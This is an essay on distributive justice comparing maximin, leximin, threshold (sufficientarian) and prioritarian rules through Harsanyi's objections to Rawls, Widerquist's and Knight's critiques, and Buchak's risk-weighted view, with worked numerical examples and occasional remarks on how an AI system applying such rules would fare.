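Maximin and leximin give the worst-off person priority at every level, so both avoid the upward objection, and leximin also avoids the indifference objection. Harsanyi objected to what other people lose under this priority. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) describes two patients critically ill with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. If treated, Patient A, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while Patient B, who has terminal cancer, would live for several more months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle requires giving the drug to B, as the less fortunate patient, while utilitarians and common sense favor giving it to A.

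The rules agree with Harsanyi's description only under certain assumptions about how well each patient's life has gone. Suppose we score whole lives, and if the patients die now, A's life scores 40 and B's scores 38 because of the cancer. The antibiotic would raise A to 80 or B to 38.5. The lower of the two scores is 38 if A is treated and 38.5 if B is treated, so maximin and leximin both require treating B, even though he would gain half a point and A would gain forty.

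If both lives would instead score 40 without treatment, the lowest score is 40 whoever gets the drug. Maximin then ranks the two choices equally, while A gets the drug under leximin because 80 is higher than 40.5. If B had already lived much longer than A and scored higher, A would get the drug under both rules. So leximin does not always favour the patient with less to gain. But the size of the gain has no influence once the worst-off person is identified, so a two-point difference in the patients' pasts can decide who lives.

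Shortfall rules are less extreme here because both patients may be below the threshold. With the original scores and a threshold of 60, treating A leaves a plain shortfall of 22 and treating B leaves 41.5, so the rule favors treating A. The result is the same with any exponent up to 13.

In Harsanyi's second case, a society of two people has met their material needs and has a surplus to spend on education. Person A has exceptional mathematical ability and an intense desire to study higher mathematics. Person B has a severe intellectual disability, and training could bring only a small improvement, such as learning to tie shoelaces. Harsanyi then imagines a large society that could slightly improve one disabled person's condition with a very expensive treatment, but only by denying higher education to some of its most talented members. He objects that the difference principle requires the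 treatment no matter how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it.

These cases assume that the disabled person has the lowest welfare, which is not obvious, since a person with a severe intellectual disability may be happy and the would-be mathematician may be miserable. But Harsanyi's objection would still apply if the disability were replaced with a condition that causes constant pain. Threshold rules give B's training no special priority if B has enough. If only B falls below the threshold, a rule that gives absolute priority to people below it requires funding the treatment, as leximin does.

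These cases are weaker objections to Rawls than to a welfare formula that an AI system applies to individuals, because Rawls restricted the difference principle to social institutions. He also has a more direct reply. As Harsanyi reports it, this reply appeals to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. If we deny B a benefit because A would gain more, we supposedly use B as a means to a larger total.

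Harsanyi answers that refusing someone a resource is not the same as using him. Giving the antibiotic to A takes nothing from B's body or property, and B had no prior right to it. Harsanyi adds that if refusal does count as using someone, then denying A a full recovery for the sake of a small benefit to B also treats A as a means, and A loses far more. This is a convincing reply to the Kantian argument, but it does not show that we should simply add up the benefits.

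Rawls also warned against relying on counterexamples, since every theory is probably wrong somewhere and what matters is which is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi agreed that his theory and Rawls's would usually lead to similar decisions. But he thought that only cases where they differ can help us choose between them, and that his examples count against Rawls's basic principle rather than a minor detail. An AI system that makes millions of decisions would also face unusual cases more often than a constitution does.

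### When the minimum becomes a maximum

Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that a threshold does not avoid such demands if people below it have absolute priority. It seems to avoid them because people can spend the rest as they like once everyone reaches a modest level.

He assumes that a society can provide a sufficient income for all its healthy members. He also assumes that no amount of spending could prevent or fully treat every illness, accident and crime that leaves somebody below the line, but that more spending would always help some of those people. He offers no data for these factual assumptions and considers them uncontroversial.

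Speed limits illustrate the argument. Lowering the limit by one mile per hour slightly inconveniences drivers and prevents a few deaths and serious injuries. If slower traffic pushes anyone into poverty, the government can compensate them, but it cannot compensate someone who died in a crash. Absolute priority therefore requires the reduction. The same reasoning requires each further reduction until the roads are completely safe, there are no cars, or lowering the limit again would damage the economy so much that it would push more people below the threshold than it would save.

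Widerquist applies the argument to one of Crisp's own examples. Crisp held that no number of chocolates for the well off could justify leaving someone in serious pain. But trucks that carry chocolate sometimes injure people, so a society that never accepted pain for the sake of chocolate would have to shut down the industry.

If the three assumptions hold, all the resources that people would use above the threshold go to increasingly difficult cases below it, and the sufficiency level becomes the most that anyone may have. But taking everything above the threshold would remove most people's incentive to earn more and leave less money for medical care, so a rule that only tried to help people below the threshold would let some doctors and entrepreneurs keep more than enough. Widerquist says that sufficientarians have more trouble accepting demands for incentives than Rawlsians do. Even if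 the rule allows incentives, people would keep their extra resources only where this helped someone below the threshold, so they would still lack the freedom that a threshold seemed to promise.

Sufficientarians could limit their principle to income and leave health and safety to other principles. Widerquist thinks Rawlsians can do something similar, since the difference principle concerns how to divide the benefits of cooperation. But he sees no reason for sufficientarians to treat falling short through illness differently from falling short through poverty, especially when their own examples involve pain. He also notes that limiting the principle to income would exclude most of the cases in which absolute priority makes a difference.

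A higher second threshold does not solve the problem either. If nothing above the upper threshold matters while anyone is below it, that threshold becomes the maximum instead. If small benefits between the two thresholds count, enough of them can outweigh bringing someone up to the lower one, which is the result Crisp wanted to avoid.

### Who bears the cost of absolute priority

Widerquist's argument depends on the combined effect of many decisions. Knight reaches a similar conclusion from single choices, in what he calls the excessiveness objection. If the sufficiency threshold is 100 points, a rule that gives absolute priority to people below it ranks (100, 100) above (200, 99), so one person loses 100 points for another to gain one.

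The total loss grows with the number of people who bear it. The rule would take 100 points from each of ten people at 200, or from each of billions, to bring one person from 99 to 100. Crisp tried to limit this by giving absolute priority only to nontrivial benefits. But some benefit must then be just large enough to count, and Knight finds it implausible that a tiny increase in a benefit's size could take it from carrying almost no weight to outweighing all benefits to people above the threshold.

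Supporters of absolute priority can reply with T. M. Scanlon's case of a man suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. We can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast that millions are watching. Most people think we should rescue him however many viewers there are. Lexical threshold views give this answer, which Segall counts in their favor.

Knight agrees about the rescue but thinks other cases support adding up small benefits. In one, an airport can either repair a shabby terminal with no risk of serious injury or build a new one, which will probably involve a handful of serious injuries during construction. The new terminal's only important benefits are shorter queues and more pleasant surroundings for ten million passengers a year. Knight thinks building it is permissible. He suggests that we react differently to the transmitter room partly because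 we can picture the victim, while the viewers are an anonymous mass. He may be right, but the transmitter room also involves a person already in pain, whereas the airport involves a small risk to each of many workers.

In another of Knight's examples, half the population are "saints", who work hard at socially useful jobs, and half are "sinners", who waste their talents or burn down their own houses. The saints deserve 200 and the sinners deserve 90. We can choose a world with the saints at 200 and the sinners at 99, or one with the saints at 100 and the sinners at 200. Lexical threshold views choose the second world because everyone there has enough.

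This objection applies to every other rule discussed here that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto. If it does not matter who has which level, the choice is between a distribution with half the people at 99 and half at 200 and one with half at 100 and half at 200. The second is better for the worse-off half and no worse for the others, so utilitarians, prioritarians and supporters of leximin all have to choose it. Changing the threshold or its weight would not help someone who finds that unacceptable. They need a rule that depends on what people have done as well as how they fare.

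Knight's other cases do distinguish between the rules. The utilitarian sum ranks (200, 99) above (100, 100), and so does prioritarianism with any ordinary curve. With the scoring function $-1/u^p$, the ranking reverses only when $p$ reaches about 69. Maximin, leximin and the lexical threshold rules rank (100, 100) higher. Knight says absolute priority for the worst off is as hard to accept as absolute priority for people below a threshold.

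### What weighting gives up

Knight suggests that sufficientarians should give people below the threshold extra weight instead of absolute priority, but he shows that this does not guarantee an acceptable result. If each point below 100 counts 101 times as much as a point above it, (200, 99) scores 20,199 and (100, 100) scores 20,200, so the weighted rule still takes 100 points from one person to give another person one point.

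If ten people are at 200 instead of one, the same weight reverses the decision, because their combined loss of 1,000 outweighs the weighted gain of 101. Knight wants this result, but it leaves the weighted rule open to Crisp's objection that enough tiny gains to better-off people can outweigh somebody's misery. If a billion people above the line each gain a thousandth of a point, their total gain of a million outweighs the loss when 99 people fall from 100 to 0. A larger weight would lower the number of people who could be harmed this way, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

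Knight notes that weighted sufficientarians also have more to justify than their rivals. Like prioritarians, they need a function for how priority declines as people become better off. They also need to set a threshold and decide how much reaching it counts compared with everything else. Knight admits that absolute priority is attractive partly because it avoids that last choice.

Timmer tries to keep some absolute protection while limiting how much others lose. He sets a lower threshold, which might mark basic needs, and a much higher one, which might mark more than enough for a very good life. Benefits below the lower threshold have absolute priority over benefits above the upper one, but only extra weight against benefits between the two. Unlike earlier proposals with two thresholds, his does not give absolute priority over benefits to people just above the lower one.

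Someone in poverty would therefore have absolute priority over a billionaire but not over a person with an ordinary income. Timmer accepts that a small but nontrivial gain for one very badly off person would outweigh an extra year of excellent life for each of a billion people above the upper threshold. He replies that such choices rarely arise, and that there may not be a billion people at that level. If the upper threshold corresponded to a fortune of $30 million, only about 295,000 people worldwide would have been above it in 2020.

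Timmer's proposal has a more basic problem, which is that it can rank outcomes inconsistently. Suppose the thresholds are 10 and 100, and an AI system has three options. Option X raises one person from 5 to 6. Option Y helps enough people at 50 to outweigh that gain. Option Z helps people at 500, with gains large enough to outweigh those under Y. Timmer's weights can therefore rank Z above Y and Y above X. But X benefits someone below the lower threshold and Z benefits only people above the upper one, so absolute priority ranks X above Z, which contradicts the other two rankings.

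A designer would have to give up one of them. If Z can never outweigh Y, the upper threshold becomes an ordinary absolute line, and if Y can never outweigh X, the lower threshold becomes one. If Z can outweigh X, nothing has absolute priority. The proposal captures a common intuition that billionaires should give way to the very poor sooner than ordinary earners should, but a system that needs a complete ranking cannot have both Timmer's absolute priority and all of his trade-offs.

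Whether priority is absolute or finite therefore matters more to the downward objection than whether there is a threshold. Imagine one person at 9.9 and a million people at 1,000. Both leximin and a lexical rule with a threshold of 10 would lower the million to 10 if that were the only way to bring the one person up to 10. If the person instead started at 10 and could reach 10.1 only if everyone else were lowered to 10.1, leximin would lower them, while the threshold rule would leave them at 1,000. The threshold ends the person's absolute priority once they reach 10, but it doesn't limit how much others can lose to get them there. If Widerquist is right that illness and accidents always leave somebody below the line, a system that serves a large population will nearly always face a choice like the first.

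The table assumes that the shortfall exponent is at least 1 and that the two-stage rule's scoring function rises more and more slowly throughout.

| Rule | Upward objection | Indifference objection | Downward objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Applies | Applies | Applies when one more person can reach the line |
| Shortfall only | Avoided | Applies | Applies to losses above the line |
| Two-stage rule | Avoided | Avoided when shortfalls are equal | Applies to losses above the line |
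| Total welfare minus a weighted shortfall | Avoided | Applies unless the rule adds priority above the line | Limited by the weight |
| Prioritarian sum | Avoided | Avoided | Limited by the steepness of the curve |
| Maximin | Avoided | Applies to inequalities that leave the lowest level unchanged | Applies at every level |
| Leximin | Avoided | Avoided | Applies at every level |

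## Harsanyi's charge of extreme risk aversion

Besides the hospital and education cases, Harsanyi objected more generally to how Rawls reached his principles. Both men asked what a rational person would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Rawls's answer was the difference principle, and Harsanyi's was average utility. Harsanyi thought only someone absurdly afraid of risk would choose the difference principle.

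### From the veil to average utility

Harsanyi used the idea first, in "Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-Taking" (1953) and "Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility" (1955). He restated it in 1975 with the example of a wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official. That is only a personal preference, and to make a moral judgement the capitalist would have to choose between the two systems as if he did not know his position in either.

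The argument has three premises:

1. The right principles are those that a rational person would choose without knowing which member of society they will be.
2. A rational person maximises expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products.
3. Behind the veil, a person has the same chance, $1/n$, of ending up in each of the $n$ positions in society.

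The expected utility of any social arrangement is then

$$\frac{1}{n}u_1 + \frac{1}{n}u_2 + \dots + \frac{1}{n}u_n$$

which is the average utility of its members, so a rational person chooses the arrangement with the highest average.

Suppose the welfare levels in the five-policy example are utilities in this sense. Policy A then offers equal chances of 2, 9, 40 and 90, so its expected utility is 35.25. Expected utility is 17.5 for B, 10.75 for both C and D, and 8.5 for E. A has the highest expected utility, but under maximin the choice is C or D.

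*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that Harsanyi's equal probabilities treat people equally ex ante, before they know their positions. Under A, everyone behind the veil has the same prospects, even though one person will end up at 2 and another at 90. The paper also mentions critics who doubt that all rational people would accept either Harsanyi's or Rawls's answer. Rawls shares a version of the first premise, so his dispute with Harsanyi is mostly about the other two.

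### Acting as if the worst were certain

Harsanyi imagines someone in New York who gets two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it means flying there, with a tiny chance of dying in a crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each choice, which is a poor job if they stay and death if they go. It therefore requires staying, however unlikely the crash and however good the Chicago job.

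Suppose death has a utility of 0, the New York job 50 and the Chicago job 100. If the chance of a crash is one in a million, going to Chicago has an expected utility of 99.9999, and staying would maximize expected utility only if that chance were at least one half. If the New York job were worth 1 instead of 50, maximin would still require staying, but staying would maximize expected utility only if the chance of a crash were at least 99%. This is why Harsanyi says that people who follow maximin act as if the worst case were certain or nearly so. He adds that they could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

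Harsanyi attributes the problem to a failure of continuity. Maximin responds smoothly to changes in welfare levels, but not to changes in probability. It favours New York even if the chance of a crash is one in a trillion, and Chicago only if the chance is exactly zero.

Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a bad rule for choices under uncertainty. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, calls it "extremely risk-averse or pessimistic". Rawls compares his principles to those a person would choose if an enemy were going to assign them their place in society, but he adds that people behind the veil do not believe they have such an enemy. He also does not assume that they are unusually timid. They do not know their own attitudes to risk, and he wants to show that his principles are rational for anyone whose aversion to uncertainty is within the normal range. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*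 calls it a myth that Rawls "proved by game theory" that maximin is the best strategy for prudent people, a claim he would have rejected himself.

### How much risk aversion maximin requires

Economists often measure risk aversion with a utility function for income $c$ in which a single number $\gamma$, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, fixes how cautious a person is:

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma \ne 1), \qquad u(c) = \ln c \quad (\gamma = 1)$$

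Suppose that a person has equal chances of an income of 10 and an income of 100. The certain income $x$ that they would find equally good satisfies

$$u(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}u(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(100)$$

If $\gamma = 1$, then $x$ is the square root of $10 \times 100$, or about 31.6. If $\gamma = 2$, then $1/x$ is the average of $1/10$ and $1/100$, so $x$ is about 18.2.

| Relative risk aversion $\gamma$ | Certain income judged equally good |
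|---|---|
| 0 | 55 |
| 1 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 10.8 |
| Tending to infinity | Tends to 10 |

For large $\gamma$, the certain income is close to $10 \times 2^{1/(\gamma-1)}$, which approaches 10 as $\gamma$ grows. The gamble is worth exactly 10 under maximin, so maximin is the limiting case as risk aversion goes to infinity.

The difference between very high and infinite risk aversion is clearer when the bad result is unlikely. If a gamble gives a one-in-a-million chance of an income of 10 and otherwise an income of 100, a person with $\gamma = 2$ values it at just under 100. A very cautious person with $\gamma = 10$ values it at about 46, and under maximin it is worth 10.

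Maximizing average utility can also lead to a great deal of redistribution. If everyone has $\gamma = 2$, two people with incomes of 20 each have a higher average utility than two people with 10 and 100, although their total income is 40 rather than 110. Harsanyi's rule accounts for ordinary aversion to risky incomes because that aversion affects the utilities being averaged. He objects to caution beyond that.

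The earlier prioritarian functions that approached leximin also fit this scale, because $-1/u^p$ has relative risk aversion $p + 1$. The exponent of 5 that reproduced leximin's ranking of the five policies corresponds to $\gamma = 6$, which is high but finite. Only infinite risk aversion agrees with leximin in every case.

### Are there probabilities behind the veil?

Rawls says maximin can be reasonable when people have no good basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure, and face alternatives that could have intolerable outcomes. He thinks the choice behind the veil has all three features to a high degree.

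Rawls argues that people behind the veil have no evidence that they are equally likely to occupy each position in their society. Assuming equal chances would rest only on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally probable when there is no evidence about them. Rawls grants that equal probabilities are the natural choice if we must use some, but he thinks people would not base such an important decision on them, especially since they have to justify it to their descendants. He also doubts that they could list the kinds of society they might live in.

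Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if she loses. Whichever bet you take, you act as if its outcome has a probability of at least one half. In the same way, a person who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if they were almost certain to be worst off, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that belief. He adds that the point about descendants also counts against maximin, because if an ancestor gave undue priority to the worst-off person, everybody else would have a legitimate complaint.

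A single choice, like the one in the election example, can be consistent with some probability even when a person's choices as a whole may not be consistent with any. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, discusses Daniel Ellsberg's example. One urn contains 51 red and 49 white balls, and a second contains 100 red and white balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins $10, which suggests they expect more than 49 white balls in the second. But they also prefer the first urn when white wins, which suggests they expect fewer than 49. They seem to dislike unknown odds as such, and often keep their preferences even after someone points out the inconsistency.

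This makes it less obvious that rational people must assign probabilities, but it does not support maximin. Either urn can leave a person with nothing, so maximin ranks the urns equally, but most of these people clearly prefer one. Peres finds better support for Rawls's caution in social norms that require people to be prudent when they decide for others, though those norms still permit some risks, such as parents driving their children to school.

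Harsanyi also defends equal probabilities without evidence, suggesting that they can express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. Rawls makes a similar point as a criticism, saying that equal probabilities indirectly stipulate the utilitarian principle. Harsanyi seems right that a thought experiment about impartiality can stipulate them. But maximin is also impartial, since it ignores who occupies the worst position. Harsanyi gets from equal probabilities to average utility through the second premise, that rational people maximise expected utility.

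### A guaranteed minimum and an intolerable worst case

Rawls's other two features do not require us to give up probabilities. If gains above the guaranteed minimum matter very little and falling below it would be terrible, a person who maximises expected utility will also play safe. Suppose levels below 7 have a utility of 0, and levels of 7 or more have a utility of 1 plus a tiny bonus for higher levels. C and D then have expected utilities just above 1, while B's is about 3/4. This fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin gives reasonable results only where maximising expected utility would lead to much the same choice.

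But these features support a threshold better than they support maximin. They divide outcomes into those a person could live with and those they could not. If the division comes at 6 instead of 7, B, C and D are all acceptable, and even a slight interest in further gains favours B. Maximin rejects B because its lowest level is one point lower, although Rawls's second feature implies that this point matters very little. If every option leaves somebody in an intolerable position, the third feature gives no special reason to make that position slightly less terrible when doing so means enormous losses elsewhere.

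Rawls could answer that people behind the veil do not know where the line between enough and not enough falls, since they know neither their own aims nor what their society can provide. Raising the minimum as high as possible would then be the safest way to reach it. However, uncertainty about the line does not lead to maximin either. If the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, a person at level $u$ below 10 has a $u/10$ chance of having enough. The average chance is 0.775 for A and E, 0.875 for B, and 0.825 for C and D, so B is the best policy. In general, maximising this average gives the same ranking as minimising the plain shortfall from 10.

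Rawls illustrates the same difficulty with an example. The table shows what each of two options yields in two possible circumstances, where $n$ can be any positive whole number.

| Option | First circumstance | Second circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | $n$ |
| Second | $1/n$ | 1 |

Maximin always selects the second option. If $n$ is 2, that seems sensible to a cautious person, who secures 0.5 units and gives up a chance of one extra unit. If $n$ is a million, someone who follows maximin gives up a chance of almost a million extra units to secure a millionth of a unit. Rawls concedes that this becomes irrational when $n$ is large enough. He also considers a version in which a billion dollars for the better off depends on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny.

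Rawls replied that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities, which cannot arise in a society that also has equal liberties, fair opportunity and a competitive economy. In 1974, he answered Harsanyi's cases similarly, by restricting maximin to large-scale institutions. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". He argued that instead of one doctor and two patients, we can consider whether a health service should give priority to the hundreds of thousands who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply.

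Harsanyi is right that numbers alone can't make the difference, and a national health service is surely a major institution. Rawls can still say that we should judge a whole system of institutions together instead of testing each budget separately. But an AI system that ranks any list of options it receives may receive the difficult ones too.

A natural compromise is to maximise average utility while guaranteeing everyone an acceptable minimum. Rawls later argued against this compromise on grounds of publicity, reciprocity and stability.

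### Keeping the agreement

Rawls has another argument, which treats the choice behind the veil as an agreement that binds everyone permanently. A person can take a gamble while intending to get out of it if it goes badly, but nobody can make an agreement in good faith unless they expect to keep it even if the worst happens to them. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping it the strains of commitment. *The Strains of Commitment* emphasises that this argument does not depend on whether maximin is a rational rule of choice.

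It also explains how an unlikely result can have so much influence without anyone treating it as likely. If nobody at level 2 could accept policy A, nobody can sincerely agree to it, whether the chance of ending up at that level is one in four or one in a million. But this again rules out only results that people could not accept, so B passes if a person at 6 could accept her position.

The better off may feel strains too. Moving from B to D lowers person 3 from 25 to 8 and person 4 from 30 to 20. Rawls says that people who lose the benefits of clearly unjust institutions will know that they could not have kept those benefits. This reply applies to person 3 only if we have already shown that B is unjust.

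Rawls adds that citizens would know which principle governed their society. Under a public principle of utility, some people would have to accept worse prospects over their whole lives so that others could have more, which could damage their self-respect and their willingness to cooperate. A utilitarian can reply that average utility already includes such damage. Rawls answers that the average might then be higher in a society that publicly affirmed his principles, in which case even people who cared only about the average would have reason to choose them, including the difference principle. This is a good reply, but it depends on how people would react psychologically to living under each principle.

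### Do gambles measure welfare?

Harsanyi works with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which we infer from the risks people are willing to take. Rawls objected that these utilities reflect attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that the utilities show how much things matter to people. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, we can infer he assigns at least a thousand times as much utility to $1,000 as to $5, perhaps because he badly needs a large sum. Someone who would take serious personal and financial risks to attend university probably wants to go very much.

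But another man could value the two sums differently and buy the same ticket because he enjoys long shots. The choice alone does not tell us which explanation is right. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists Amartya Sen and John Weymark among the main contributors to a long debate about the ethical meaning of Harsanyi's results. They object that the axioms of expected utility guarantee a function that ranks a person's gambles by its expected value, but not that this function measures how well the person fares.

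Suppose everyone's welfare has a definite size, and people rank gambles by the expected logarithm of their welfare. They would find a certain welfare level of about 31.6 as good as equal chances of 10 and 100. Adding up their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities then means adding up logarithms, so an outcome with two people at about 31.6 is as good as one with a person at 10 and another at 100, although total welfare is about 63 in the first and 110 in the second. Harsanyi's argument would therefore support a form of prioritarianism about welfare, not the utilitarian sum of welfare.

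Harsanyi can avoid this conclusion by saying that welfare is whatever a person's choices between gambles reveal. But then his argument cannot justify adding up welfare scores from other sources, such as satisfaction ratings in an AI system's training data. This limit gives maximin little support, because maximin would follow only if people were infinitely averse to risks to their welfare.

Rawls also doubts that the average Harsanyi describes is anyone's expectation. In an ordinary gamble, one person values all the outcomes by their own aims. Behind Harsanyi's veil, the chooser values each position by the aims of the person who occupies it, as if the chooser had none. Harsanyi answers that the same psychological laws govern everyone. If I had your biology and life history, I would presumably have your preferences, so I can compare our utility levels by imagining what mine would be under those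 conditions. He adds that we already judge a dormitory's fish-heavy diet by the students' taste for fish rather than our own.

This makes comparisons between people intelligible, at least in principle. But Rawls thinks people behind the veil know they have some fundamental commitments, such as a religion, without knowing which, and would refuse to gamble with them. That seems a better reason for protecting freedom of conscience than for maximising the lowest level of welfare.

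### Buchak's middle position

Rational people may be able to give bad results extra weight without giving them all the weight. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, accepts Harsanyi's framework but replaces expected utility with a rule that allows for this. Her example is someone deciding whether to leave a dull, stable job, with a utility of 4, for a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so someone maximising expected utility would take the risk. Under maximin, the start-up's value is that of its worst outcome, 1, so the person would stay in the job.

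Buchak divides the gamble into successive gains. The person is sure of at least 1, has an 80% chance of gaining 3 more, a 30% chance of gaining another 2, and a 1% chance of one more. A risk function $r$ turns each probability $p$ into a weight. If $r(p) = p^2$, the start-up is worth

$$1 + 0.64 \times 3 + 0.09 \times 2 + 0.0001 \times 1 = 3.1001$$

and the person keeps the stable job. If $r(p) = p$, the rule is expected utility, and if gains that are less than certain get no weight at all, it is maximin.

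For four people, behind a veil with equal chances, the value of a policy is

$$u_{(1)} + r\!\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)\big(u_{(2)} - u_{(1)}\big) + r\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\big(u_{(3)} - u_{(2)}\big) + r\!\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\big(u_{(4)} - u_{(3)}\big)$$

With $r(p) = p^2$, the worst-off person gets a weight of 7/16 and the others get 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Steeper functions put more weight on the worst off.

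| Risk function | Weight of the worst-off person | Ranking of the five policies |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.25 | A, B, C and D tied, E |
| $p^2$ | 0.44 | A, B, D, C, E |
| $p^4$ | 0.68 | B, D, C, A, E |
| $p^6$ | 0.82 | D, C, B, A, E |

Buchak thinks that a wide range of risk functions is rational and a somewhat narrower range is reasonable. To choose one for society, she relies on the principle that when we don't know people's attitudes to risk, we should decide for them using the most cautious reasonable attitude. She calls the resulting view relative prioritarianism. It gives weight to everyone's welfare, but more to the welfare of people who are worse off than others.

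This is probably the most plausible way to derive priority for the worse off from the veil, because it explains the caution without treating the worst case as certain. But the result depends on which attitudes are reasonable. If nothing more cautious than $p^2$ qualifies, policy A still wins and person 1 still ends up at 2. Harsanyi would also reject the rule because it violates one of the technical postulates of expected utility theory, and he finds those as compelling as the simpler ones.

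Buchak's rule also lets unaffected people influence a ranking. Suppose we apply it to three people with $r(p) = p^2$, so that the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 from worst off to best off, and we can move two of them from welfare levels (5, 20) to (6, 18). If the third person is at 0 either way, the change raises the score from 35/9 to 36/9. If the third person is at 100 either way, it lowers the score from 185/9 to 184/9. Under leximin and the utilitarian sum, the third person's level does not affect the ranking. An AI system that used Buchak's rule would need to know how people it could not affect were faring before it could choose.

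### Leximin without a gamble

A supporter of leximin also need not derive it from a gamble. Hammond equity, anonymity and strong Pareto together imply leximin, and none of these axioms involves probabilities or attitudes to risk. Someone who accepts them can consistently take the job in Chicago, because they concern conflicts between people, not the risks a person takes with their own life. Rawls likewise promised in 1974 to defend maximin distribution without relying on the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty.

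*A Theory of Justice* suggests one such reason. Rawls starts with an equal division because nobody behind the veil has grounds to expect more or to accept less. People then allow inequalities that improve everyone's situation, and those who benefit least have "so to speak, a veto". But a veto on falling below equality is not enough to justify maximin. If an equal division would give all four people 5, then B, C and D make everyone better off, and the veto excludes only A and E. To choose D over B, Rawls must also claim that persons 2, 3 and 4 cannot justify their larger gains under B to person 1, who would be one point better off under D.

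The charge of extreme risk aversion therefore does not refute leximin when it is defended on the basis of equity axioms. Harsanyi's cases still count against leximin, because they concern how much some people should give up for others.

### Maximin as an approximation

Harsanyi was willing to use maximin as an approximation in studies of income distribution and taxation, where it requires less detailed comparisons between people and does not depend on the exact shape of their utility functions for money. For example, a study based on maximin might find that the highest earners should pay a marginal tax rate of 50%, because higher rates would discourage too much work. A utilitarian also counts the highest earners' losses, and so can infer that the best rate is at most 50% and probably a little lower.

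He did not think this made maximin acceptable as a basic moral principle, since basic principles have to be exactly right. The approximation is also much safer for a tax rate, which a government can adjust by small amounts, than for a choice among a few very different options. In the five-policy example, the policies maximin selects have less than a third of policy A's average utility.

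## Thresholds when outcomes are uncertain

Harsanyi objected that under maximin, someone should turn down a good job in another city if taking it means a very small chance of dying in a plane crash. Threshold rules stop giving people priority once they have enough, but the rules described so far rank only outcomes that are certain. Whether they avoid Harsanyi's problem depends on how we extend them to uncertain outcomes. Some extensions are nearly as cautious as maximin, and others allow policies that are certain to leave somebody far below the threshold.

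### Expected shortfalls

Adler and colleagues extend the two-stage rule, which minimises shortfalls and then uses welfare above the line to break ties. They start with a list of possible states of the world, each with a known probability $\pi_s$. A policy gives person $i$ a welfare level $u_i^s$ in state $s$, and the threshold $\theta$ is the same in every state. With $g$ again a continuous function that rises with welfare, the expected shortfall and expected surplus are

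$$\bar L(u) = \sum_s \pi_s \sum_{i:\,u_i^s < \theta} \big(g(\theta) - g(u_i^s)\big) \qquad \bar H(u) = \sum_s \pi_s \sum_{i:\,u_i^s > \theta} \big(g(u_i^s) - g(\theta)\big)$$

and the ranking is

$$u \text{ is at least as good as } v \iff \bar L(u) < \bar L(v), \text{ or } \bar L(u) = \bar L(v) \text{ and } \bar H(u) \ge \bar H(v)$$

This is an ex post rule because it applies the threshold to welfare in each state, after the uncertainty has resolved. An ex ante rule would apply it to each person's expected welfare. The difference matters because a person's expected welfare can be above the threshold even if her welfare would be below it in some states. If a person has equal chances of 0 and 100 and the threshold is 10, her expected welfare is 50, so she has enough by the ex ante standard. But her expected shortfall is 5 if every point counts equally.

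### One chance in a million

Suppose the threshold is 10 and an AI system serves four people. A safe policy puts all of them at 10. A risky policy puts all of them at 100, but with a one-in-a-million chance that person 1 ends up at 5 instead.

The expected shortfall is zero under the safe policy and 0.000005 under the risky one, so the ex post lexical rule chooses the safe policy. The 90 points that each person would almost certainly gain do not affect the choice. The choice would be the same with a different function $g$, a risk of one in a trillion, or a billion more people who would also gain 90 points.

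Maximin also favours the safe policy if we apply it to the worst possible outcome for anyone, which is a welfare level of 10 under the safe policy and 5 under the risky one. A threshold on expected welfare favours the risky policy. Person 1's expected welfare under that policy is 99.999905, so everyone has enough by that standard, and the surplus is much larger than under the safe policy.

The lexical rule and worst-case maximin can select different policies when every option involves some shortfall. Suppose the threshold is 10. One policy leaves person 1 at 5 for certain, and another leaves her at 10 except for a one-in-a-million chance of 4. Everyone else is at 10 either way. The lexical rule selects the second policy, because a one-in-a-million chance of a shortfall of 6 counts for less than a certain shortfall of 5. Worst-case maximin selects the first, because its worst outcome is 5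 rather than 4.

*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) illustrates the difference with a medical example. A patient will die without treatment, and any of three medicines would cure him, but they have probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of causing a fatal reaction. Worst-case maximin ranks the medicines equally, because the patient could die whichever one the doctor chooses. The lexical rule picks the safest. This answers part of Harsanyi's complaint, because the rule responds to probabilities when it compares one shortfall with another. But if the patient only had a headache, which could be left untreated, a rule that gave avoiding death lexical priority over relieving headaches would reject even the safest medicine.

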